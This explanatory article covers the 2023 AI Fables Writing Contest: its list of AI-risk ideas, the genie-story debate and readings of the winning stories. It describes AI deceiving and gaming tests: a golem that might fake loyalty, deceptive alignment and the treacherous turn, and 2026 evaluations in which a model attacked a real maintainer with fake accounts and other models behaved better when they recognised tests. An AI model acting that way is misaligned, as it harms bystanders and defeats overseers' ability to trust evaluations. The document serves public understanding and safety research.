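# The AI Fables Writing Contest of 2023 and its winning stories

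## What was the AI Fables contest, and what did it ask writers to do?

The AI Fables Writing Contest was a 2023 short-story competition about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks. Damon Sasi, a fiction writer who posts online as Daystar Eld, organised it. *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* (Daystar Eld, 2023) invited stories that would each help readers understand some part of the problem of building safe AI, and offered three cash prizes. It appeared on 12 July 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, and on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI risk. Sasi named the winners that November.

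A fable is a short story that conveys a lesson, often with animals or stock figures such as kings and genies. LessWrong users were writing fables long before the contest, and the site's *Parables & Fables* page lists stories going back to 2006. Sasi wanted a narrower set of stories on particular ideas about AI. Most of those ideas came from a post that another writer had published about four months earlier.

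### Bard's post of March 2023

On or about 22 March 2023, a new LessWrong user, Bard (2023), asked in *AI Fables* which ideas about AI a fiction writer might try to communicate. Bard had worked out the post's ideas in discussion with Sasi and Elizabeth Garrett. In a comment, Sasi addressed Bard as Adam. Another commenter found the username odd because Google had opened sign-ups for its chatbot Bard that same day. Bard replied that the name joined AI with storytelling.

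Bard began with a list of messages about AI that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, hoped people would spread. These included that humanity should worry about conflict with misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those of its makers), that AIs might behave deceptively and so make evidence of safety misleading, that companies should demonstrate safety before deploying powerful systems, and that alignment research, the work of giving AI the right goals, is a great thing to do. Bard set the list aside because its items were conclusions, and looked instead for smaller ideas, the "nuts and bolts" that readers could use to reach their own conclusions.

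Part of the reason was craft. Bard argued that fiction works through detail and can carry a large message only by way of something more specific. Bard also disliked propaganda and did not want to tell people what to think. In a footnote, Bard gave perhaps the best reason: Bard was quite unsure how likely AI was to cause human extinction, but far more confident that people could learn something from the concepts behind the worry. A writer with those views can honestly show how a machine might come to pursue the wrong goal, but cannot honestly build a story on the moral that catastrophe is coming.

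Ideas and conclusions are harder to separate than this suggests. Bard chose the ideas because they underlie the case for AI risk, and a reader who absorbs all of them will probably end up more worried. Still, each idea can be true even if the overall case fails, and a reader can accept some and reject others. That is harder to do with Karnofsky's messages.

Bard favored fiction because conveying an idea differs from conveying an intuition. People spend their lives predicting other people, so they tend to imagine an AI as a kind of person. A reader can agree with an essay that an AI's psychology may be alien and still imagine a person. A story can make the reader feel the mismatch by showing human characters confronting the alien. Bard hoped this would help people who build AI, people who work on its safety, and the wider public. The post offered no evidence that stories have this effect,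 and the fable is in one respect an awkward choice, since the animals in fables usually talk and reason like people.

Bard imagined tales "that could be read around a fire on a winter's night" and hoped someone might one day collect them. Sasi replied in the comments that a writing competition might be a good way to get such stories. He tentatively planned one for late April or May, but it opened in July.

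### The ideas in the call

Daystar Eld gave his own reason for the contest, which was that fiction has shaped what people expect of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for better and for worse" and will continue to. AGI is an AI that can match humans across the whole range of mental work. Daystar Eld then repeated Bard's list with small changes and added a fifth heading. Neither writer defined the terms, which most users of the two sites already knew.

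The only entry under the first heading, on the basics of AI, was that neural networks are black boxes. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a vast collection of numbers that training adjusts automatically. No programmer writes the rules it ends up following, so even its developers cannot easily tell why it gives a particular answer. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might help them find out.

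The AI "psychology" heading covered the idea that AI systems think in alien ways. Bard had called this likely, while Sasi stated it as fact and added that even an AGI would probably not value things that people take for granted. Two theses support this idea. Orthogonality is the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine need not be kind. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off, so an AI with a harmless-looking goal might still compete with people for power. The heading also covered agency. An AI might be an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach goals, or it might only simulate agents, as when a language model writes a villain's speeches without having the villain's aims.

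The third heading covered dangers and contained most of the technical vocabulary. Outer misalignment means that developers train an AI towards a goal that differs from what they want. Its usual cause is reward misspecification, a training score that fails to capture the developers' intentions. A commenter under *AI Fables* gave an example from US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who had described a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade a strike. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton later explained that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run it.

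Inner misalignment means that an AI ends up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it towards. This can happen through goal misgeneralisation, in which the AI learns a goal that matches the intended one during training, then follows it in situations where the two goals require different actions. For example, if a program learns a video game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, it may learn to run right instead of to fetch the coin, as its developers intended. Nobody will notice until someone moves the coin. The score was correct in this case, so a better one would not have fixed the problem.

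In deceptive alignment, an AI behaves well because it expects to gain by appearing aligned. Safety tests then reveal little, since a deceptive system and a trustworthy one both pass. The treacherous turn is the moment when such an AI is strong enough to get its way and stops cooperating. The last danger on the list was recursive improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which in turn designs an even better one. The speed of that loop affects takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would leave people little chance to notice and correct a mistake.

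A fourth heading covered the wider world in which AI operates, including singletons and multipolar scenarios. A singleton is a single AI or group with decisive control over everyone else, so everything depends on its goals. In a multipolar scenario, several powerful AIs or groups exist with none in charge, and they may harm one another and bystanders by competing. In an arms race, for example, each side can have sensible reasons to hurry, yet the outcome can be one that nobody wanted. The last topic under the heading was rights for AI. Some AI systems might deserve rights, but people might also grant them to a system that has no mind, and then find that those rights kept them from restraining it when they needed to.

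Sasi's new heading was the psychology of existential risk, or x-risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. He asked for characters who take such risks seriously without being overwhelmed by dread, and for stories about social and cultural changes that might help people coordinate against them. The idea came from his comment under Bard's post, where he argued that readers who share a character's thoughts and feelings can learn what it is like to be that sort of person, and so gain a model for how to act. Most heroes who face the end of the world spend the whole story fighting it, but people who worry about real existential risks spend most of their time on ordinary life, among others who do not share the worry and may find them a little strange. Sasi knew of few stories about that experience.

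This addition changed the character of the brief. Bard's ten ideas are claims about machines and the politics around them, so a reader could in principle check whether a story gets them right. Sasi's heading is for stories that help people live under a threat. Fiction can plainly do that, but there is no right answer for a judge to test such a story against.

Entrants could write about topics outside the list, as long as the story related to unaligned AI and gave readers a better understanding of some future they might face. Bob Jacobs said his entry, "The Black Knight's Gambit", fell outside all the proposed topics. It was about the danger of using one AI to control another.

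### Model stories, rules and entries

Daystar Eld pointed to the television series *Black Mirror* as a modern counterpart of Aesop and the Brothers Grimm. His prose examples were Daniel Abraham's "The Cambist and Lord Iron" and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Truer Love's Kiss", neither of which involves AI. Entrants could choose any setting. He was most interested in stories "that don't moralize at readers" and that help people understand the issues and work through their feelings about them. He also wanted a story to teach something "reasonably clearly". Much of the difficulty of the assignment lay in teaching clearly without moralizing.

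The call for entries did not specify how much background knowledge writers could assume. One commenter, Nick Laing, supposed that almost anyone could understand a fable, and gave as an example a Yudkowsky story about creatures who sort pebbles into correct heaps. Another user, dr_s, who later shared in the prizes, disagreed, writing that the story relies on concepts readers must already know. dr_s argued that a fable for the general public should avoid a term like "utility maximizer" (an agent that always picks whatever scores highest by its own measure) and instead present a situation that makes the concept clear.

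The top three stories would receive at least $1,500, $1,000 and $500, and more if further donations arrived. Sasi preferred stories of about 6,000 words or less. Writers could send longer ones, but judging would stop at the 6,000th word. He accepted outlines as well as finished stories, allowed several entries per person and promised not to penalise spelling or grammar mistakes. "Just show us the seed of a good story," he wrote. Most entrants posted a link to a Google Doc under the contest announcement, but those who wanted anonymity or hoped to sell first publication rights elsewhere could send their work privately. On LessWrong, a comment under *Announcing the AI Fables Writing Contest!* directed entrants to the EA Forum version.

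People could also enter existing work, including other people's. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked whether new stories would be more valuable than a collection of the best old ones, given two centuries of fiction about artificial minds since *Frankenstein*. But he acknowledged that most of that fiction predates the last ten or twenty years of thinking about AI safety. Sasi replied that he had considered such a collection and welcomed existing stories for that reason.

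The contest had two deadlines, which confused some entrants. Stories had to arrive by the end of 1 September for their authors to be considered for a writing retreat in Oxford, and by 1 October to compete for the prize money. The first deadline brought in a cluster of entries, some unfinished. One user posted the opening 1,200 words of a story about death, taxes and counterfeiting and promised to keep working on it.

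Ten days after the call, dr_s posted an entry and wondered why there were so few others. Sasi explained that the rest had come by private message. He eventually counted between 33 and 40 submissions, depending on how he counted them. The entrants included both experienced and new fiction writers, and both AI specialists and people new to the subject. Sasi had planned to distribute the prizes in October, but on 3 November he was still finishing the results post, having spent time checking permissions with authors. He published it that month. Richard Ngo won first prize, Alexander Wales second and dr_s third. Sasi used "we" when giving the judges' opinions but did not name any other judges.

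### Do genie stories teach the wrong lesson?

Bard had recommended tales of djinn and golems to explain outer misalignment, because a servant that does exactly what it is told may still not do what its master wants. A commenter under *AI Fables* called such stories a trap. The commenter wrote that stories about choosing an AI's preferences badly made sense before deep learning, when it seemed possible that people would control those preferences. Now nobody could make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) want a particular thing, or give it preferences that would survive as it grew smarter, so a genie story warned about a mistake people could not yet make.

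The commenter was probably Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and a founding figure of LessWrong. The commenter mentions having written a story of this kind in that earlier era, and Yudkowsky had published one in November 2007. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind and makes a specified outcome happen by resetting time until it does. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. You cannot describe a rescue to the device, so you tell it to increase the distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each condition you add still leaves other ways for her to die, because what you want includes her life, her health, her state of mind and many other things you didn't think to mention. Yudkowsky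 concludes that a genie is safe only if it shares all the values you would use to judge the result.

This story works only if the device aims at whatever its user enters, and the comment disputes that assumption. Developers can't type a goal into a deep learning system. They reward some outputs and discourage others, and training produces a system with whatever internal aims happen to yield good outputs. If those aims don't include fulfilling the user's wish, its wording hardly matters.

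Another commenter defended the tales, arguing that they show why it matters to get the wish right. The commenter also said the objection assumes too much about the future, because deep learning had not produced AGI and might never do so. Even if it did, the commenter argued, people might still find a way to give such systems particular goals or orders.

Yudkowsky continued the argument in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, where he maintained that "nobody has a way of getting an AI to point at anything". Matthew Barnett, another LessWrong user, replied that the 2007 essay portrays the difficulty of spelling out what you want without missing a case, and that this seems easier now that large language models exist. Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human wishes accurately, and that the hard part is making it care about them. He also objected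 to discussing the problem in terms of outer and inner alignment, a distinction that other people drew years after his essay and that he did not consider clear. These disagreements show that the contest's list is not settled science.

Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about how much danger remains, but both of their views make the literal-minded genie a less accurate picture of modern AI. Barnett thinks AI is getting better at understanding what people mean, while Yudkowsky thinks it may understand them perfectly and still not aim to do what they want.

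Martin Randall, a third user in those exchanges, pointed out that readers of a parable have to work out which of its features carry over to the real case. Someone who hears that the kingdom of heaven is like a pearl, and goes looking for it inside oysters, has misread the parable. A reader who concludes that AI will be mindless because the Outcome Pump is mindless has made the same kind of error. Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024 because, in his view, people were citing it as a claim that AI would fail to understand human values. That essay states its argument in full, so a fable that leaves its argument unstated runs a greater risk of being misread.

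Genie stories can at least convey more than one idea. A commenter on Bard's post supplied a scene from *Soul Bound*, a novel serialised online, in which a singer named Kafana tries out three genies. The weakest does small favours harmlessly. A stronger, malicious one responds to a request for a sausage by causing a string of deaths, until she tells it to learn what she would approve of. The strongest is eager to help but grants only a single wish that can never be undone, and each wish she tries goes wrong. Her companion then wishes for the weak genie to become as powerful as the strong one, and it does, which illustrates recursive improvement. But all three genies still act on the wishes people give them, so the objection applies to this scene too.

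Bard's post had already partly answered the complaint, since it treated outer misalignment as the problem that old stories cover and asked for a new fable to cover inner misalignment. Sasi kept both kinds of misalignment on his list. The complaint is a strong objection to a collection made up only of genie stories, but a much weaker objection to including one.

### Stories of good futures

Twenty-three minutes after the call went up on the EA Forum, a user named Tachikoma objected to its focus on disaster. Tachikoma wrote that writing about AI had become so fixed on existential risk that it was like driving into the future while staring into the rear-view mirror, and asked where the prizes were for fiction that imagines a future people would want and how to aim for it. Tachikoma was writing a longer work of that kind and asked whether the only way to encourage more was to pay for it oneself.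 Daystar Eld replied that a story could show a good future and still teach something true about how AI works, or about the risks people overcame to get there.

That is correct but incomplete. Almost everything on the list was either a danger or an idea that helps to explain one, although the call also mentioned the "opportunities" of safe AI along with its challenges. A hopeful story qualified if it also taught something about risk, but one meant only to make a good future vivid fit the call less well.

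The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, had already paid for hopeful fiction, though Tachikoma thought nobody did. In 2022 it ran a worldbuilding contest for futures in which AGI turns out well. A commenter recommended that contest under Bard's post, while conceding that it was "undoubtedly propaganda of some sort". The joke reflects a real difference between the two projects, because the institute's contest asked for a future to aim at, which is itself a conclusion, while Bard had asked for stories that leave the conclusions to the reader.

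## What does the winning story, "The King and the Golem", say about trusting a machine?

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who won the $1,500 first prize, was working at OpenAI when the contest ran. His story is only a few pages long and never mentions AI. A king has everything he wants except trust, because anyone near him might be scheming for his throne. He decides to study trust to learn how to gain it, and promises great riches to whoever brings him the most trustworthy thing in the kingdom.

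### The six offerings

A teacher brings the king her book of lessons. She says nobody can know the future, but people do know mathematics, chemistry and history. The king asks his wisest scholars whether she is right, and each of them finds new errors in the book. He therefore rejects established knowledge as a basis for trust, because fallible people wrote it down. This is the least convincing of his rejections, since a book with some errors may still be right on almost every page, and the scholars could find the errors only by relying on the same kind of knowledge.

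A farmer offers his plow, which he knows in every detail. The king has him plow the fields near the palace, where the soil is richer than the farmer is used to, and the plow often sinks too far. The farmer had learned from long use how the plow behaves in his own fields, and he assumed it would behave the same way everywhere.

A merchant brings a sick old beggar he met on the road and will look after for the short time the man has left. The beggar has no family and nothing to gain from betraying him, and the merchant thinks this makes true trust possible. When the king asks how he became so poor, the beggar says that neighbours refused to help when his crops failed, bandits murdered his son, and his wife fell ill and died while working for a pittance. The king offers him revenge on the people who wronged him if he will denounce the merchant, and he quickly agrees. The merchant had relied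 on the beggar's interests, but he considered only what the beggar might want from him and overlooked the revenge that only the king could give.

A mother brings the king her young daughter, whom she has raised to say only good words and do only good deeds. She admits that the girl has strayed once or twice, but says that she disciplines her firmly and that the girl learns fast. The king forbids anyone to discipline the child for a month, and by the end of it she is as wild as anyone in the palace. Upbringing fails as a reason for trust because the mother could not tell good character from a habit of avoiding punishment. The king's test is also flawed, because a month at court may have spoiled a child who arrived with a good character.

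An economist brings statistical tables and says that individuals may change, but large numbers of them follow laws that people can trust. The king points to a place where the trend changed fifteen years earlier and asks why. The economist has a long explanation, but admits that he found it only afterwards. The king then promises him great rewards if he can say when the next such change will come, and great penalties if he gets it wrong. The economist searches his tables, finds no answer and leaves the court that night. A pattern in past data may hold for a long time, but people can't tell from the data when it will stop.

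Finally, a philosopher brings the king a mirror, because by the king's own standards only the king is truly trustworthy. The king orders him whipped. The philosopher protests that this would be unjust and capricious and would weaken the loyalty of the king's subjects. The king grants that these arguments have merit, but asks why the only trustworthy person in the land should doubt his own judgment because of arguments from much less trustworthy people. The philosopher begs to take it all back. Someone who trusts only himself has no reason to accept correction from anyone, even when the correction is right.

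### The golem passes every test

The king decides that if nothing trustworthy exists, he will have to build it. Over many years, his craftsmen make a golem, the artificial servant of Jewish legend, from the sturdiest materials, and his scholars write all their knowledge on the scroll that animates it. For another year, the king and many others give the golem instructions, watch it carefully and record every mistake so that someone can fix it, until months pass without anyone detecting another.

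The king is still unsure, so he looks for harder tests. He tempts the golem with freedom, fame and fortune, and it rejects them all. He lets it roam the palace and promises that it may act however it wishes, and his servants report that it behaves impeccably. He sends it to do every kind of work across the city, and its labour brings the kingdom great wealth.

These tests repeat earlier ones, though Ngo doesn't point this out. The temptations are like the bribe that won over the beggar, the freedom of the palace is like the child's month without discipline, and the jobs in the city are like the unfamiliar soil for the plow. The golem passes where the others failed. But no scholar checks its scroll as the scholars checked the teacher's book, and nobody can say when its long run of good behaviour will end, a question the economist couldn't answer either. Servants also reported on the golem,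 so someone was watching while it was supposedly free to do as it liked.

Meanwhile the golem becomes more powerful. Scribes keep shrinking the writing in its head so that more knowledge and experience will fit. It starts to help the scholars do their work and the king's officers enforce his laws, and it often finds a way to carry out his intentions without causing the usual resentment. One day, when the king hears about yet another problem it has solved, he realises that it is now wiser and more capable than he is.

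These events resemble the making of a modern AI system, though Ngo leaves readers to draw the parallels. The scroll is like a network trained on human writing, the year of corrections is like the later training that rewards good answers, and the work in the city is like a public release. The first parallel is imperfect because scholars wrote the scroll in words they understood, whereas nobody writes the numbers in a neural network. The golem ought therefore to be easier to inspect than a real system.

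### The offer to burn

The king summons the golem to his garden. He says he could no longer notice or stop it if it began to plot against him, so he asks whether he can trust it enough to let it remain "the right hand of the crown". The golem answers that its makers designed, built and raised it to be trustworthy, and that none of its mistakes came from malice. The king replies that many of his courtiers also appear trustworthy but scheme against him.

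The golem then offers to prove its obedience by having the king order it to set fire to the building while it stands inside. The fire would destroy it, but the king would know that it obeyed him to the end. The reasoning is respectable, because an act can prove loyalty if a traitor would lose too much by imitating it, and a golem that wanted the throne could not take it if it burned.

But the golem could offer to burn without expecting to burn. The king spent years and a fortune on it, and it knows how much he would hate to lose it. A disloyal golem could predict that he would call it out of the fire at the last minute, and could make the offer just to gain his trust. The golem agrees that it might do that if it were untrustworthy and could predict him so well, but says the instructions in its head compel it otherwise.

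That would settle the question if the king could check it, but neither he nor any of his scribes can, because the instructions took many men many years to write. He therefore has no more reason to believe what the golem says about its instructions than what it says about its loyalty. The king concludes that trusting it will be "a leap of faith, after all". He takes off his crown and feels its weight in his hand while the golem stands silently in front of him. They stay like that until the sun has set, and Ngo never reveals what the king decides.

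How much the king can learn from the offer depends on the golem's intelligence. A disloyal golem that could not predict the king would be afraid to make the offer, in case he accepted it, so the offer would be good evidence that a simple golem was loyal. The better the golem understands the king, the less he can learn from the offer. The contest's term for what the king fears is deceptive alignment.

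### What the offer is worth

Invented numbers make the king's problem more precise. Suppose that after the golem's years of service he is 90% confident that it is loyal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, requires him to estimate how often each kind of golem would offer to burn. If a loyal golem would do so with probability *a* and a disloyal one with probability *b*, then:

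confidence after the offer = (0.9 × *a*) ÷ (0.9 × *a* + 0.1 × *b*)

When *a* and *b* are equal, as the king fears, they cancel out and his confidence stays at 90%. But a disloyal golem that could make the offer might still make it less often than a loyal one, perhaps because it worries that he will let it burn. If loyal golems make the offer 99% of the time and disloyal ones 50%, his confidence rises to 0.891 ÷ 0.941, or about 94.7%. The offer has then cut the chance that the golem is disloyal nearly in half, from 10% to 5.3%, so the king is a little too quick to dismiss it.

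He would need much more to feel secure. The offer would raise his confidence to 99% only if disloyal golems made it no more than 9% of the time, which is hard to believe of a golem that can predict a reprieve. The offer could even count against the golem. If 99% of disloyal golems would think of this trick but only half of loyal ones would, his confidence should drop to about 82%. Asking for the offer again would hardly help, since a golem that was willing to bluff the first time would presumably do so again.

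### What could separate the two kinds of golem

The king could let the fire burn. Suppose a loyal golem would stay inside 99% of the time, and a disloyal one only 5% of the time, because it would run once it saw that no reprieve was coming. If the golem stays, the king's confidence in its loyalty rises to 99.4%, but the fire destroys it, so the result is useful only if he owns another golem with the same scroll. AI developers are closer to that position because they can copy their systems, but a copy that expects other copies to survive gives up less by letting someone delete it. Burning also proves at most that the golem is obedient, and an obedient golem could still govern badly.

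A better test would be one the golem could not recognise as a test. The king would have to arrange what looked like a real chance to seize power, with no servants in sight, and fool a golem wiser than he is. He had a better chance of fooling it in its first year, when it was simpler. But scribes have added much to the scroll since then, so results from that year may not apply to the golem in the garden.

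The remaining possibility is to read the scroll. The scribes could then look up the golem's instructions instead of relying on its behaviour. Interpretability researchers hope to do the same with neural networks. The king gives up on this idea rather easily. If many men could write the instructions, many men could check them, each taking a part, although they might miss a danger that arose from how the parts worked together.

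### The cost of trusting nothing

The judges said that the story explores how hard it is to verify that people, tools or beliefs are trustworthy, or to feel justified in relying on them. They also saw a subtler theme, that trusting nothing has consequences too. Ngo gives some support for this, since the golem has made the kingdom rich and its laws easier to bear, and a king who dismissed it would lose both. In the last sentence the day is "lost to twilight" while the king hesitates, which suggests that indecision is harmful too.

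The certainty the king needs depends on what is at stake. At 94.7% confidence, the odds of loyalty are about 18 to 1, so trusting the golem is worthwhile on average only if the harm from its betrayal would be less than about 18 times the benefit of its loyal service. That is easily true of a golem that bakes bread, but may well be false of one that could take the throne and keep it for ever. The king could therefore keep the golem working in the city but stop using it to enforce his laws, a compromise that neither of them raises in the garden. It may be too late for that, since he admits that he could no longer stop the golem if it turned on him.

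A LessWrong reader objected that the king relies on other people from the start. When he promises the economist a reward, he assumes that other people are guarding the treasury and counting the money. He trusts his subjects to obey him because he is king, and his offer to attract people who can build something trustworthy. The reader suspected that the king's real problem is that he cannot trust his own judgment, which even a perfect golem could not fix.

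The objection is right about the king's standard. He rejects the book because scholars tell him it contains errors, though the scholars make errors too, and he learns how the golem behaves from servants who might lie. He could not run a palace if he acted only on certainty. But relying on his subjects is different from relying on the golem. There are many subjects, they can report on one another, and none is much more capable than the rest. A dishonest treasurer can steal only some of the gold before another official notices, whereas the king expects that nobody would notice in time if the golem turned against him.

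### Models that recognise a test

Researchers who tested real AI models in 2026 faced versions of the king's problem. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it was targeting as simulated.

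In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation and added up to 16 facts to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. The more facts they added, the more often Mythos 5 acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16 facts in its notes, it continued the attack every time. Even after the researchers added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. This gap between what the model acknowledged and what it did is a good reason to discount the golem's assurances about itself. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5's reasoning probably leaned towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task, rather than following a long-term plot.

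The newer models are more like the golem. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another later Anthropic model, in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted a delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought the targets were real.

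One way to measure the effect is to tell a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, and in 7% when the instructions began with a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice spent a few days on the work, used a single task, and called the findings very tentative.

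Anthropic can also read a little of the scroll, using tools that examine a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) noted that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readouts linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The king would have wanted to know whether that awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, and by how much, but according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no indication of either.

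Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had raised a similar concern in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. The assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected that more remained undetected. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.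 They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on the company's account of its models. Anthropic also had the right to veto their review, though it removed nothing.

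## What ideas do the other chosen stories convey?

Alexander Wales won the $1,000 second prize with "The Oracle and the Agent", in which people rely on something wiser than they are, as Ngo's king could not bring himself to do. Wales had not published the story when Sasi announced the results, and only the judges' description is available. The judges liked how it showed that better-than-human decision-making is easy to defer to. Each decision in the story is reasonable and does more good than harm, but small mistakes and inconsistencies in policy lead to calamity.

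Individually good decisions can add up to a disaster. Suppose a thousand villages each choose their own seed, and each loses its harvest one year in five. An oracle then offers advice that fails only one year in a hundred, so every village is right to take it. But the villages used to fail in different years and could feed one another. Now they all sow the same seed, so when the oracle is wrong, they all starve. Over a century, the chance of at least one such year is about 63%.

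Inconsistent advice can also lead people in a circle and leave them worse off. Suppose the oracle advises a town to move its granary from the hill to the river, where transport is cheap, then to the port, because the river floods, and then back to the hill, because of pirates. Each piece of advice sounds sensible, but if every move spoils a tenth of the grain, the granary ends up where it started with about 73% of its contents. Philosophers call a loop like this a money pump.

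Neither example comes from Wales's story, but both show why such a failure is hard to catch. People would check the oracle by comparing each of its decisions with what a person would have chosen, and the oracle's would usually be better. That check would miss the danger, which comes from how the decisions combine. The story also doesn't need a villain. Most of the dangers in the contest's call involve an AI with the wrong goal, but the judges' description of the story mentions only mistakes and inconsistency.

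### Two accounts of the same stories

The $500 third prize went to dr_s for two stories that roughly tied, "Mirror, Mirror" and "The Tale of the Lion and the Boy". The judges enjoyed both as new versions of familiar tales, but they described what the stories are about differently than dr_s did in the comments under Daystar Eld's call.

dr_s described "Mirror, Mirror" as "mostly about orthogonality and the difficulties of alignment". It starts from a well-known fairy-tale device, presumably the magic mirror in "Snow White", and relies on something that dr_s thought the technology of 2023 could mostly do already. The judges called it a fun twist on a classic that explores "interpretability errors".

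Orthogonality would teach readers that a brilliant mirror need not care about the queen, whereas the lesson of interpretability is that the queen may be wrong about why the mirror answers as it does. The remedies also differ, since better tools for looking inside a mirror would not by themselves give it better goals. The judges may instead have meant that the mirror misinterprets a question, which would bring the story closer to outer misalignment.

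One plot could support all of these readings. Suppose craftsmen train a mirror to name the fairest person at court by showing it portraits and the courtiers' votes. The painters happened to dress the most admired sitters in blue, so the mirror learns to look for blue. It is right every time until the queen wears red. One reader may correctly conclude that the mirror was very capable but beauty was never its goal, another that somebody should have looked inside it, and a third that the craftsmen chose their portraits badly.

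The two accounts of "The Tale of the Lion and the Boy" are easier to reconcile. dr_s called it a general allegory of "trying to manage a superintelligence to your advantage", and used talking animals, as fables traditionally do. The judges read it as an analogy for a gap in intelligence and for the illusion of transparency, based on old tales of children raised by animals. The illusion of transparency is people's tendency to overestimate how well others can tell what they think or mean. Speakers' words seem clearer to them than they are because they already know what they meant.

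Together, these accounts suggest that the boy stands for the superintelligence and the lion for whoever hopes to profit from it. On this reading, dr_s named the project and the judges named two reasons it might fail. The lion cannot foresee what a cleverer creature will do, and it may wrongly assume that the boy has understood what it wants. If so, the story cleverly addresses the problem that animals in fables reason like people. Readers who are used to imagining an AI as a less capable version of themselves here belong to the more capable species, and can see how little a lion would understand of a human's plans.

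### How precisely can a fable teach?

The judges gave each story only a sentence of praise, so they may have mentioned a secondary theme without missing the main one. dr_s had also posted both descriptions publicly before the judging ended. The disagreement over "Mirror, Mirror" is therefore weak evidence that the story fails to convey orthogonality. It is better evidence that a well-informed reader can enjoy the story and learn from it, yet describe its theme differently from the author.

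Other entrants had the same difficulty. Maryam Ali Khan and Riley Harris wrote "My husband says AGI is like a cat", set in a world that a global government runs with the help of AI. A fellow entrant praised its style but was "not sure I get the moral". Another entrant, philgoetz, withdrew a fable from the contest and in October published an essay, "De Dicto and De Se Reference Matters for Alignment", explaining why the fable's problem was harder than it looked. The title refers to a distinction in the philosophy of language. A person who wants "me" to be safe has a *de se* wish, one about himself as himself. A machine that copied the wish word for word might want safety for itself instead of for him. A story can easily show a machine making this mistake, but a reader who doesn't know the distinction may think the machine is just selfish.

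Leaving out technical terms, as dr_s had advised, makes a story easier to follow, but readers may not know which concept the writer had in mind. This matters little for a general audience. Someone can learn from "Mirror, Mirror" that a clever machine might not share its owner's aims without knowing the technical term for this. Readers who want to know what to do about the problem need more precision, and an essay is probably better for them.

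### The honourable mentions

Sasi said that many more stories deserved a mention, but limited himself to three. One was a poem about strategies that look weak at first but scale very differently. Something that starts at 1 and doubles every day reaches only 32 after five days, while something that grows by 100 a day reaches 500. The doubling quantity takes the lead on the tenth day, and after twenty days it has passed a million while the other has reached 2,000. This helps prepare readers to think about recursive improvement, because an AI that improved itself might seem unimpressive until shortly before it surpassed everyone.

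The second is an illustrated, rhyming fable that shows several basic parts of AI and how hard interpretability is. It fits the first heading in the call, on neural networks as black boxes, better than any of the prize winners do.

The third, "This is What Kills Us" by Jamie Wahls and Arthur Frost, is a set of brief comic scripts in which helpful, likeable AI tools destroy the world by accident. The two writers later worked on a 42-page screenplay with much the same premise for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that animates essays and stories about rationality and AI. In that draft, two men named Brad and Dan get hold of a prototype called Bot and give it careless orders. When they ask for money, Bot puts about $10 million into data centres full of improved copies of itself, which set out to crash the American economy so that Bot can buy the Federal Reserve with its euros. When they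 want a hostile commenter to stop, Bot takes over a military drone and kills him. Brad is not worried, because he thinks that if Bot could destroy the world, somebody else would have destroyed it already.

The screenplay drew detailed criticism on LessWrong. One reader said that a bot needs some common sense to understand English, so it is odd that Bot cannot understand a phrase like "don't screw us over". The reader expected a real system to go wrong by forming its own slightly mistaken idea of what following instructions means, noticing that people would object, and secretly working against them. Another thought the scene with the commenter might not work once viewers could ask a chatbot to stop the comments and watch it install the right plug-in.

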